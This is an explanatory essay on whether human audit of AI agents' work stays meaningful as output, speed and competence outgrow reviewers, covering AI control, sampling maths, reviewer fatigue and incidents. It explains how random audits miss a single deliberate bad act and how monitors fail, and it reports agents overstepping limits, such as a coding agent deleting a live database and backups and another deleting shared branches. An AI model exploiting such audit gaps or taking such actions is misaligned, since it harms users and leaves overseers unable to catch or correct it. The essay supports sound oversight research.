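# Whether human audit stays meaningful as AI models outpace their reviewers

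## What is human audit, and why does AI control rely on it?

In a human audit of AI, a person examines an AI system's work to decide whether it is sound and safe. The auditor usually reads a selected part of the work, often after the system has finished it. Programmers have long read each other's code, and factories have long put inspectors at the end of the line. In those settings, the checker usually knows about as much as whoever did the work, and the work arrives at a pace that people can follow. Both conditions are harder to meet when AI models write software, run experiments and operate other programs, and they become harder still as the models improve.

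### Approval, monitoring and audit

A company that sells payroll software might give some of its programming work to a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. The agent submits each edit as a proposed change, and customers use the change once it goes live. One change, meant only to help with debugging, might also write employees' salaries to a log file that outsiders can open. The employees are equally exposed whether the agent did this by mistake or on purpose.

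Approval means that a person permits one action before the AI takes it. At the payroll company, an engineer reads the change and accepts or refuses it. If the engineer refuses, the change does no harm and there is nothing to undo, because no salaries have been paid with it.

Monitoring happens while the agent works. A monitor is an automated system, often another model, that reads the agent's actions and flags some of them for attention. In some set-ups a flag halts the agent, so the engineer can stop the job halfway or take away the agent's access. In others the agent keeps working, and the log file may be live before anyone opens the alert.

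An audit usually comes last, after the changes under review have taken effect. Suppose a security engineer reads forty of the week's changes on Friday and finds a line that has exposed a file to outsiders since Tuesday. The engineer can undo the change, delete the file, search for similar mistakes and tighten the agent's permissions, but nobody can recall the copies outsiders have already made.

People often call all of this "human oversight", which hides an important distinction between control and oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs. Oversight is what people do afterwards, or through management and governance, to find and fix failures and give everyone a reason to avoid future ones. The engineer's approval is therefore control, and the Friday audit is oversight.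 A monitor doesn't fit neatly into either category. The paper classes anomaly detection as oversight, but it prevents failures only if a human intervenes, and that intervention is control.

An audit that finds a leak nobody can undo has prevented nothing. In general, review after the fact can repair damage only when the damage is reversible, as when a bank spots a fraudulent transfer in time to reverse it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that passive review after the event may fulfil a manager's duties and still be insufficient to prevent loss of control.

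The distinction between control and oversight also depends on how a company arranges its work. Their example is an automated factory line with a quality inspector at the end, which can be described as a machine plus a separate overseer or as a single system with inspection built in. Similarly, the payroll company's Friday audit works as a control if the company holds each week's changes until the audit is over, but it is oversight if the changes go live first, even though the same engineer reads the same forty changes.

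A late audit still has some use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, distinguishes layers of oversight by what each can change. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer watches results across many patients and retrains the system when its performance drifts. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. The Friday audit comes too late for Tuesday's salaries, but it may show that the agent keeps treating log files carelessly, and the company can act on that.

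### Trusted and untrusted models

The salary leak affects the employees the same way whether or not the agent did it on purpose, but intent matters a great deal to anyone designing the checks. An agent trying to get a bad change through has a reason to make it look ordinary, whereas a careless agent's mistakes are random.

AI control is the research field that plans for the second kind. It studies how to deploy models so that people prevent serious harm even if the models are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that this work is needed because nobody can currently guarantee that highly capable systems will act as humans intend. The institute counts AI monitors and human auditing among the field's promising measures.

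Researchers sort models by how far a developer will rely on them. An untrusted model is a capable model that its developer cannot assume will behave well. A trusted model, usually a weaker one, is a model the developer is willing to rely on as a checker. Trust here concerns the risk of deliberate misbehaviour and has little to do with skill, so a trusted model may be honest and still miss the salary leak. AI control broadly means limiting what an untrusted model can do and having trusted models and people check its work. Because people's time is scarce, much of the design effort goes into deciding where to use it.

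The terminology is confusing because an audit can belong to the research field called AI control and still count as oversight under Manheim and Homewood's definitions. They note that their "control" only partly overlaps with the field of that name.

When models take over the checking, their work also needs to be checked. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

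### Why people and procedures count as part of the safeguard

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop what AI systems do. Published definitions differ, mostly over how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology that is closer to an auditor's concerns, in which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement on whether people can regain lost control, or on whether an AI must surpass human intelligence before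 control can be lost.

Older arguments were often about the model alone. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the foundational literature treated loss of control mainly as a threshold, where a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that writers still mostly discuss a failure to constrain the AI itself. These arguments depend almost entirely on the model's abilities and aims, and hardly mention the human reviewer, such as a security engineer with forty changes to read.

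A sociotechnical account treats the model and the people, procedures and organisation around it as one system, an approach that appeals partly for practical reasons. Stix and colleagues separate factors inside a model (its capabilities and propensities) from factors around it (where it is deployed, what resources it can reach and what permissions it has). They concentrate on the factors around the model because those inside it are still so poorly understood. The payroll company cannot inspect its agent to learn its aims, but it can decide now whether the agent may publish a change without approval.

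*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) borrows a method that safety engineers have used for decades on systems unrelated to AI. The method describes any hazardous operation as a loop in which a controller acts on a process through actuators, learns about the process through sensors, and chooses actions using an internal picture of how the process behaves. An accident happens when the loop fails to keep the process within its safety limits, so the method treats every accident as a loss of control.

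At the payroll company, the engineer is the controller, and the agent and its code are the process. Logs and submitted changes are the sensors, and the power to undo a change or revoke access is the actuator. The engineer's beliefs about what the agent can do and tends to do are the internal picture, which may go out of date the day the company installs a new model. The loop can fail even when every part works as designed. For example, the agent completes its debugging task, the log records what it should, and the engineer reads all forty changes in the sample, but the sample doesn't include the bad change.

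Barrett and colleagues find one encouraging precedent in the chief executive, who uses layers of reporting and authority to direct thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than the executive. They add that AI may differ from human staff in speed and in how far deception can scale, and they leave open whether their method extends to superintelligence. There is disagreement about how long the sociotechnical account will hold as models improve.

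People can also lose control of AI without any model resisting. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a distinction between active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss, where people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. A company that loses control passively might keep holding regular audits for years. Whether such audits work matters to optimists as well as pessimists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts find catastrophic loss of control implausible, partly because they expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour.

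### Four conditions for a meaningful audit

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer's presence alone has no value. They say that an overseer can notice a problem only if the information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, and a workable intervention must exist. For a person auditing an AI's work, these preconditions can be summarized as four conditions: the reviewer sees the relevant item, can judge it, judges it in time, and has the power to act.

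A reviewer can miss the bad change even when it is in the sample. Gaube and colleagues point out that cues may be hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. The line that writes salaries to a log looks harmless by itself, and the server setting that lets outsiders open the log belongs to another team.

Ensuring that reviewers can judge it is harder. Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons why human reviewers miss mistakes. Some reviewers are merely fallible, and further review helps, since two tired engineers will catch more mistakes than one would. Others lack the understanding needed to find a given type of failure, and further review by people like them does not help. If none of ten engineers knows that the log is public, all ten will pass the change.

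They write that tests or formal guarantees can cover changes that a language model makes to a complex system, but that real-time oversight of those changes "is not meaningful", since even the system's active developers often do not understand what a change will do. They offer this as an illustration, without measurements. The claim goes too far for small changes, such as a corrected date format, which an engineer can judge. But it is hard to dispute for an edit across sixty files of a payroll system that no current employee has read in full.

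The reviewer has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage is done. Some processes never allow this. Manheim and Homewood mention the fuel injection in a car, which runs too fast for any human to supervise. In slower processes, the time available depends on the mistake. The salary log does harm as soon as one outsider opens it, while auditors have until the end of the year to catch an error introduced into the year-end tax form in March.

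The power to act includes authority, working tools and the will to use them. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but do not, because the business depends on it or because they have staked their reputations on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation that gives reviewers responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control, and that the reviewers may become scapegoats when something goes wrong.

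Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure when nothing better exists. Suppose the payroll company's engineers read 20 per cent of the bad changes, identify half of those they read, and fix 80 per cent of those they identify before harm occurs. The audit then stops 8 per cent of the bad changes (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08). The detection rate, here 50 per cent, is the share of bad items put before a reviewer that the reviewer identifies. Even a perfect detection rate would raise the result only to 16 per cent. Coverage here is the share of bad changes that the engineers read, so a monitor that picks out the right changes can help more than reading more changes.

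### Competence, volume and speed

A reviewer can fall behind an AI system in competence, volume, or speed, and each gap damages a different part of the audit. When the gap is in competence, the reviewer cannot tell whether a change is safe, even after opening the right one and having plenty of time to study it. When it is in volume, the reviewer could judge any single change, but the agent submits far more than the staff can open. When it is in speed, the changes are few and readable, but they take effect before the reviewer finishes reading them. Barrett and colleagues add that a person who cannot react fast enough has to act on predictions, which may be poor for a complex, fast AI system.

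The remedies differ too. Hiring more engineers helps with volume, but not with competence if the new engineers know no more than the old ones. Holding every change until someone has read it deals with speed but lengthens the queue. Problems of volume and speed can both arise without an especially intelligent machine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that control can become inadequate without AI surpassing people in every cognitive domain, because more limited systems cause enough difficulty when organisations deploy them at scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

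In practice, gaps in time and skill are hard to tell apart. An engineer with too many changes to read will skim, which looks like a lack of skill. The company's records may not distinguish the two, because a change the engineer could not understand and one they had no time to understand can both be marked as approved.

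## How much can a fixed staff check when AI works faster and produces more?

The gap in volume is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the payroll company has grown and its agents now submit 10,000 changes a day. The engineers have time to read 300 of them, picked at random, and recognise 60 per cent of the bad changes they read. The 60 per cent figure is only an assumption for the arithmetic, since measured detection rates vary widely by task.

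### What a random audit catches

To catch a bad change, the engineers have to pick it and then recognise it. Call the share they pick s (here 3 per cent) and the detection rate d (60 per cent). They catch any particular bad change with probability s × d, or 1.8 per cent, and miss it with probability 1 − sd. If there are k bad changes, and missing one has no bearing on missing the next, they miss all of them with probability (1 − sd)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

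1 − (1 − sd)^k

This comes to 1.8 per cent for a single bad change and about 84 per cent for 100 bad changes on the same day.

A random audit is decent at revealing a habit but nearly useless against a single disastrous act. If an agent mishandles log files a hundred times a day, the engineers will probably notice on the first day. They will have found only one or two of the hundred cases, but they will know what to search for. If it happens once a day, they have even odds of noticing within 38 days. If it happens only once, they will miss it 98 times out of 100. Carelessness tends to produce habits, but a misaligned model with a reason to avoid attention might act only once.

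Even the 84 per cent is too high, because misses are often not independent. Manheim and Homewood distinguish fallible reviewers from reviewers who lack the necessary understanding, and reviewers of the second kind will miss the same mistakes every time. Suppose the engineers always recognise six kinds of mistake in ten and never recognise the other four. Their average detection rate is still 60 per cent. But if an agent repeats one kind of mistake a hundred times, there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody at the company can recognise it. The chance of catching at least one instance drops to 57 per cent, and it cannot exceed 60 per cent however often the mistake is repeated.

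### Ten times the output, the same staff

Now the agents speed up to 100,000 changes a day and the company hires no more staff. The engineers still read 300, or 0.3 per cent, and their chance of catching any given bad change falls to 0.18 per cent.

In the earlier example of 10,000 changes a day, if a monitor chooses which 300 the engineers read and 80 per cent of the bad ones are among them (real monitors may do much worse), the chance of catching any given bad change is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, with no extra staff. But if output grows tenfold and the monitor still flags 3 per cent of it, the engineers can read only a tenth of the 3,000 flagged changes, and the chance falls to 4.8 per cent.

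| Chance of catching at least one | 10,000 changes a day | 100,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| One bad change, random audit | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 100 bad changes, random audit | 84% | 16% |
| One bad change, monitor chooses | 48% | 4.8% |
| 100 bad changes, monitor chooses | over 99.9% | 99% |

If staff could review only a tenth as large a share of the changes, the monitor would have to cut the share of sound changes it wrongly flags to about a tenth to keep catching 48 per cent of the bad ones.

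The software researcher Martin Monperrus concludes from this kind of mismatch that people should not check AI's work at all, and proposes the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". The arithmetic supports him on single acts. But the rule is too strong for habits, because how much 300 randomly chosen items reveal about an error rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of items. If 1 per cent of changes are bad, the engineers' chance of catching at least one is about 84 per cent at 10,000 changes a day and 83 per cent at 100,000.

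The harm still grows, because the engineers now miss an average of 998 bad changes a day instead of 98, while the audit report looks the same as before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy many agents together, uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing human review, and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

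Hiring more reviewers delays overload by less time than one might expect. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, and calculates when it will exceed their capacity. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the staff postpones that date by 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. If the load grows tenfold a year, doubling the staff postpones it by less than four months.

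Naito analyzes patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit as much as they like, and excludes institutions that control their own intake. A company running its own agents controls its intake because it can tell them to do less, so its overload is partly a choice, though an expensive one. Naito also excludes work that a mechanical test can settle, which includes some software.

### Why rare mistakes are harder to catch

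Reviewers also reject changes that are fine. If the engineers wrongly reject 5 per cent of the sound changes they read, reading 300 changes a day produces about 15 false alarms. On a day with one bad change, about one rejection in 32 is correct if the monitor chooses which changes they read, and about one in 830 if the changes are chosen at random. If each rejection takes an hour to investigate, false alarms take up about two working days of staff time every day.

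Anyone in that position will start to reject less readily. Psychologists have studied the same drift in people who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, and call it the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 29 publications and found that rarity had no reliable effect on how well people can tell a target from a non-target (sensitivity), but a large effect on how much evidence they want before they report one (the criterion). When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence and so missed more of them. In experiments of this type, making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40.

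A standard model from signal detection theory shows what this could do at the payroll company. The model treats the evidence for sound and bad items as two overlapping bell curves. Suppose the engineers can tell sound changes from bad ones as well as before, but require stronger evidence before rejecting a change, so that they wrongly reject only 1 per cent of sound changes. False alarms fall from 15 a day to three, which a manager would probably welcome. But the detection rate also falls, from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent, and the monitored audit's chance of catching one bad change falls from 48 per cent to 27 per cent.

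Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and that this effect has been hard to reduce. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a study of millions of trials in a smartphone game about airport screening, found that detection rates fell as targets became rarer, following the logarithm of their frequency, and were extremely poor for the rarest items.

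These numbers may not apply directly to code, because finding a knife in a picture is a different task from understanding a change to a payroll system. In most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, targets appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, far more often than one in 10,000. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The effect was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right. Auditors rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the size of the effect for them, though its direction still seems fairly secure.

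### Paying people to look for errors that are hardly ever there

Staying attentive takes effort, and that effort achieves less as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rare.

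Suppose checking one change properly costs a reviewer $5 of effort and catches 60 per cent of errors. The company can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for every change that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who approves everything unread loses the bonus only when the AI has made a mistake. If the AI errs with probability p, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 0.6 × p, so checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the bonus is at least 5 ÷ (0.6 × p) dollars. The minimum bonus is $83 when the AI gets one change in ten wrong and $833 when it gets one in a hundred wrong. At one in 10,000 it is over $83,000, and the company would have to pay it on almost every change.

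Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. They also show that the payment must grow under any other rule that uses only the accuracy of the final output, although the minimum they prove for such rules grows more slowly than 1/p.

Their remedy is for the company to plant known mistakes in, say, 2 per cent of the items and pay reviewers a bonus of about $417 for each one they catch. The average cost is five dollars an item however accurate the AI becomes, because the incentive depends on the planted errors and not on the natural ones. A bounty on real errors would cost the same on average, but reviewers would win the $83,000 prize only once in about 17,000 items, which probably wouldn't lead many people to read carefully. Airports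 already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how they project pre-recorded images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and learn how well they are doing.

Planted errors use up some of the 300 slots, they have to look like mistakes the AI would really make, and the company must be certain it has removed every one before release. They also test only for mistakes somebody has already thought of.

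The paradox assumes that reviewers weigh only effort against money, but many engineers would also be ashamed to let a bad change through. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, though this is inferred from the theory, not measured. The summary says a rational company might instead delay adopting the better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or stop checking and accept occasional failures.

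### When the harm is faster than the reviewer

None of the arithmetic so far involves a deadline. For human intervention to prevent harm, three intervals have to fit inside a fourth:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

Extra staff do little for this, and a fast monitor shortens only the detection time.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, failed to meet the condition on August 1, 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had been updating the program that sent its orders to the exchanges, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using years before. When the market opened, incoming orders triggered the old function, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers'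 requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Senior staff saw almost immediately that an unusual position was building up at the opening, but they took much longer to work out what to do. The firm's main risk screen relied entirely on someone watching it. It didn't display the limits that the positions were breaching, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. The account where the trades were piling up held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers as well.

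The router used no AI, but it was faster than the people responsible for it, so human review had little chance of working once the program started. Review could have worked earlier that morning. The market opened at 9:30, and from about 8:01 an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Nobody acted on them, because the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC also observed that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event.

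AI agents can leave much less time than 45 minutes. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume. The company's live database and its backups were gone in nine seconds, Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. A single command caused the damage, so the amount of output the agent produced was not a factor.

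### What it costs to hold, undo or restrict

If reviewers can't work faster, a company can stop harm from starting without them, give them more time to repair it, or limit how large it can become.

Holding every action until a person approves it meets the time condition by definition. To approve 10,000 changes a day, the payroll company would need 33 times as many reviewers. Its present staff could release only 300 a day, so the company would lose 97 per cent of the agents' output. If the agents kept working at the same rate, the backlog would grow by 9,700 changes a day.

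Waits become long well before that point. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies standard queueing theory to people who review AI's work. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of reviewers' time taken up by incoming work. For one reviewer who needs ten minutes a change, given the variation that textbook models usually assume, the wait is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time and more than three hours at 95 per cent. At 100 per cent it grows without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that reviewers facing a long queue will rationally let more work through unread and spend less time on the rest.

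Having a person review every AI action may be less safe than having them review only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 items, then loses two percentage points of reliability for each additional item, down to a floor of 20 per cent. The test set was 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to classify. When the reviewer checked all of them, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When an automated guard passed on only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to real people reviewing agents.

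*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, lists four options that remain when requests for approval arrive faster than people can answer them: employ more people, send them fewer requests, block some kinds of action altogether, or refuse by default. The payroll company might hold only the 300 changes its monitor flags for approval. This would delay 3 per cent of the work and stop 48 per cent of bad changes before they went live, instead of discovering them later, but the other 52 per cent would still go live.

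Making actions reversible gives reviewers more time. PocketOS had backups, but they sat on the same volume as the live data, and the newest usable copy elsewhere was three months old. A separate backup would have limited the disaster to an afternoon's disruption. Delaying deletions and releasing changes to a few customers first also help. These measures require extra storage and duplicate systems, and they slow the work somewhat. Mistakes also get harder to undo with time, because by Friday the agents have built some 30,000 further changes on top of Tuesday's mistake. Some harms, like the salary leak, can't be undone.

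Limits on permissions work even when nobody is watching. The PocketOS agent used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave it broad powers, and the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation before carrying out the deletion. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that rules in an agent's instructions are not enforceable controls, and that restrictions have to be built into the infrastructure. At Knight, the account that accumulated unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected it to the order system. If it had, trading would have stopped without anyone having to diagnose the problem.

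These limits make the agent less useful. An agent that can't delete a volume can't clean up old ones, so a person has to do it or grant an exception, and exceptions go back into the approval queue. A hard trading limit will sometimes halt legitimate trades. Somebody also has to foresee which limits are needed. Human reviewers are better suited to this than to reading 10,000 changes a day, since permissions are few and change slowly, but they can fail at it too. Knight's compliance staff spent months reviewing the firm's safeguards before August 2012. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, and never considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

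## Do reviewers stay alert and skilled when they mostly approve?

The 60 per cent detection rate assumed for the payroll company may be far too high for people who spend the day approving an AI agent's requests, even if they know enough to judge each one. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic measured how well people judge such requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code pauses before it runs a command or edits a file, and the user allows or refuses the action.

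### The Claude Code experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers supplied by a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a command that Anthropic describes only as "clearly dangerous", and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

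The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, an automated classifier that blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. But tiredness can't be the main reason they approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83 per cent even early in a session. Perhaps they brought the habit from their own work. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so part of the decline could also be because the testers who reached the fiftieth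 prompt were the ones who clicked fastest.

If the payroll company's engineers did as badly as the testers, their monitored audit would catch a given bad change 11 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.136) instead of 48 per cent. The comparison is loose because the testers were answering prompts in the middle of another task, whereas an auditor is specifically looking for mistakes.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default in a product it sells, and in the same article it advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent, and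 he wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no database of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The bigger limitation is that the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas many harmful actions are harmful only because the user wanted something else.

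An earlier test of the classifier included cases like that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a set of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than its user intended. In one incident of this type, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it started deleting copies of code on a shared server. The classifier missed 17 per cent of the 52. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Users know what they meant by "clean up", so they may be better than the classifier at catching such actions if they read the approval prompt. The August experiment could not reveal such an advantage, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

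### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic found in August that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. In March it reported 93 per cent, so the share that users refuse had fallen by more than half. Users may have grown more careless, or the models may have improved, or the product may have started asking about different things. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if only one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of them. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because every tester saw a command that they ought to have refused.

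Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action, which suggests that they read plans more critically. The rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe ones, because they also reject safe plans when they would prefer a different design.

The same ambiguity affects records of code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects over the period,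 so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern, because people who were just learning to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely. The explanation is less clear-cut, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

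### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect findings like these to decades of research on automation. They describe approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A rest might help with fatigue, which builds up with the number of requests, but automation bias can affect even the first request of the day.

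Their explanation is that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to slow, deliberate reasoning mid-task. An agent's user also has to judge whether each step is safe while wanting the work finished, and every refusal delays it.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Spinellis's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* gives programming examples of both. Accepting a duplicated routine is an error of commission, and failing to notice a missing test is an error of omission. At the payroll company, an engineer would make the first kind by approving the line that writes salaries to a log, and the second by failing to notice that the agent never restricted access to the log. Errors of omission are probably easier to make because there is nothing on the screen to object to. Training and responsibility for lives don't remove the bias. The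 World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots went wrong about 55 per cent of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the automation's errors.

Tired users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and lists failures of user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to decide, with some reports involving both.

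Some of what looks like inattention may be a sensible response to prompts that nobody could judge from the information on the screen. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and rereading the command doesn't show what that is. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that prompts showing one raw command, the most common type in commercial products, give users the least information.

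Telling people to be careful seems unlikely to solve the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did so, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

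Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 per cent approved actions this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits, but people rarely exaggerate their carelessness, so the true rates could well be higher.

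### How reviewers lose the skill to review

Rest may restore a reviewer's attention, but not knowledge the reviewer has lost or never gained. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", an idea that goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes chemical plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed.

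Taking over from an automatic process requires skill, and skills deteriorate when people don't use them. An operator who has spent years watching the process may have become inexperienced again. But operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average when they have less. The same goes for knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

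Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. That limit may not apply to code review, since a reviewer reads something new every few minutes instead of watching a dial. The argument about practice applies better. As Spinellis points out, programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first. They don't have to understand it to approve an AI's change that has passed the automatic tests. An engineer at the payroll company could approve changes for years without discovering that they no longer understand the tax module.

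The best evidence on learning comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment by two researchers working with Anthropic. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper reports 17), and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

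The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain an error. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. The gap was smallest on reading code, which is somewhat reassuring, but a reviewer has to find what is wrong with a change as well as follow it.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. Four programmers who handed it all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more regardless. The experiment also measured how well people picked up a new skill in about an hour, not whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

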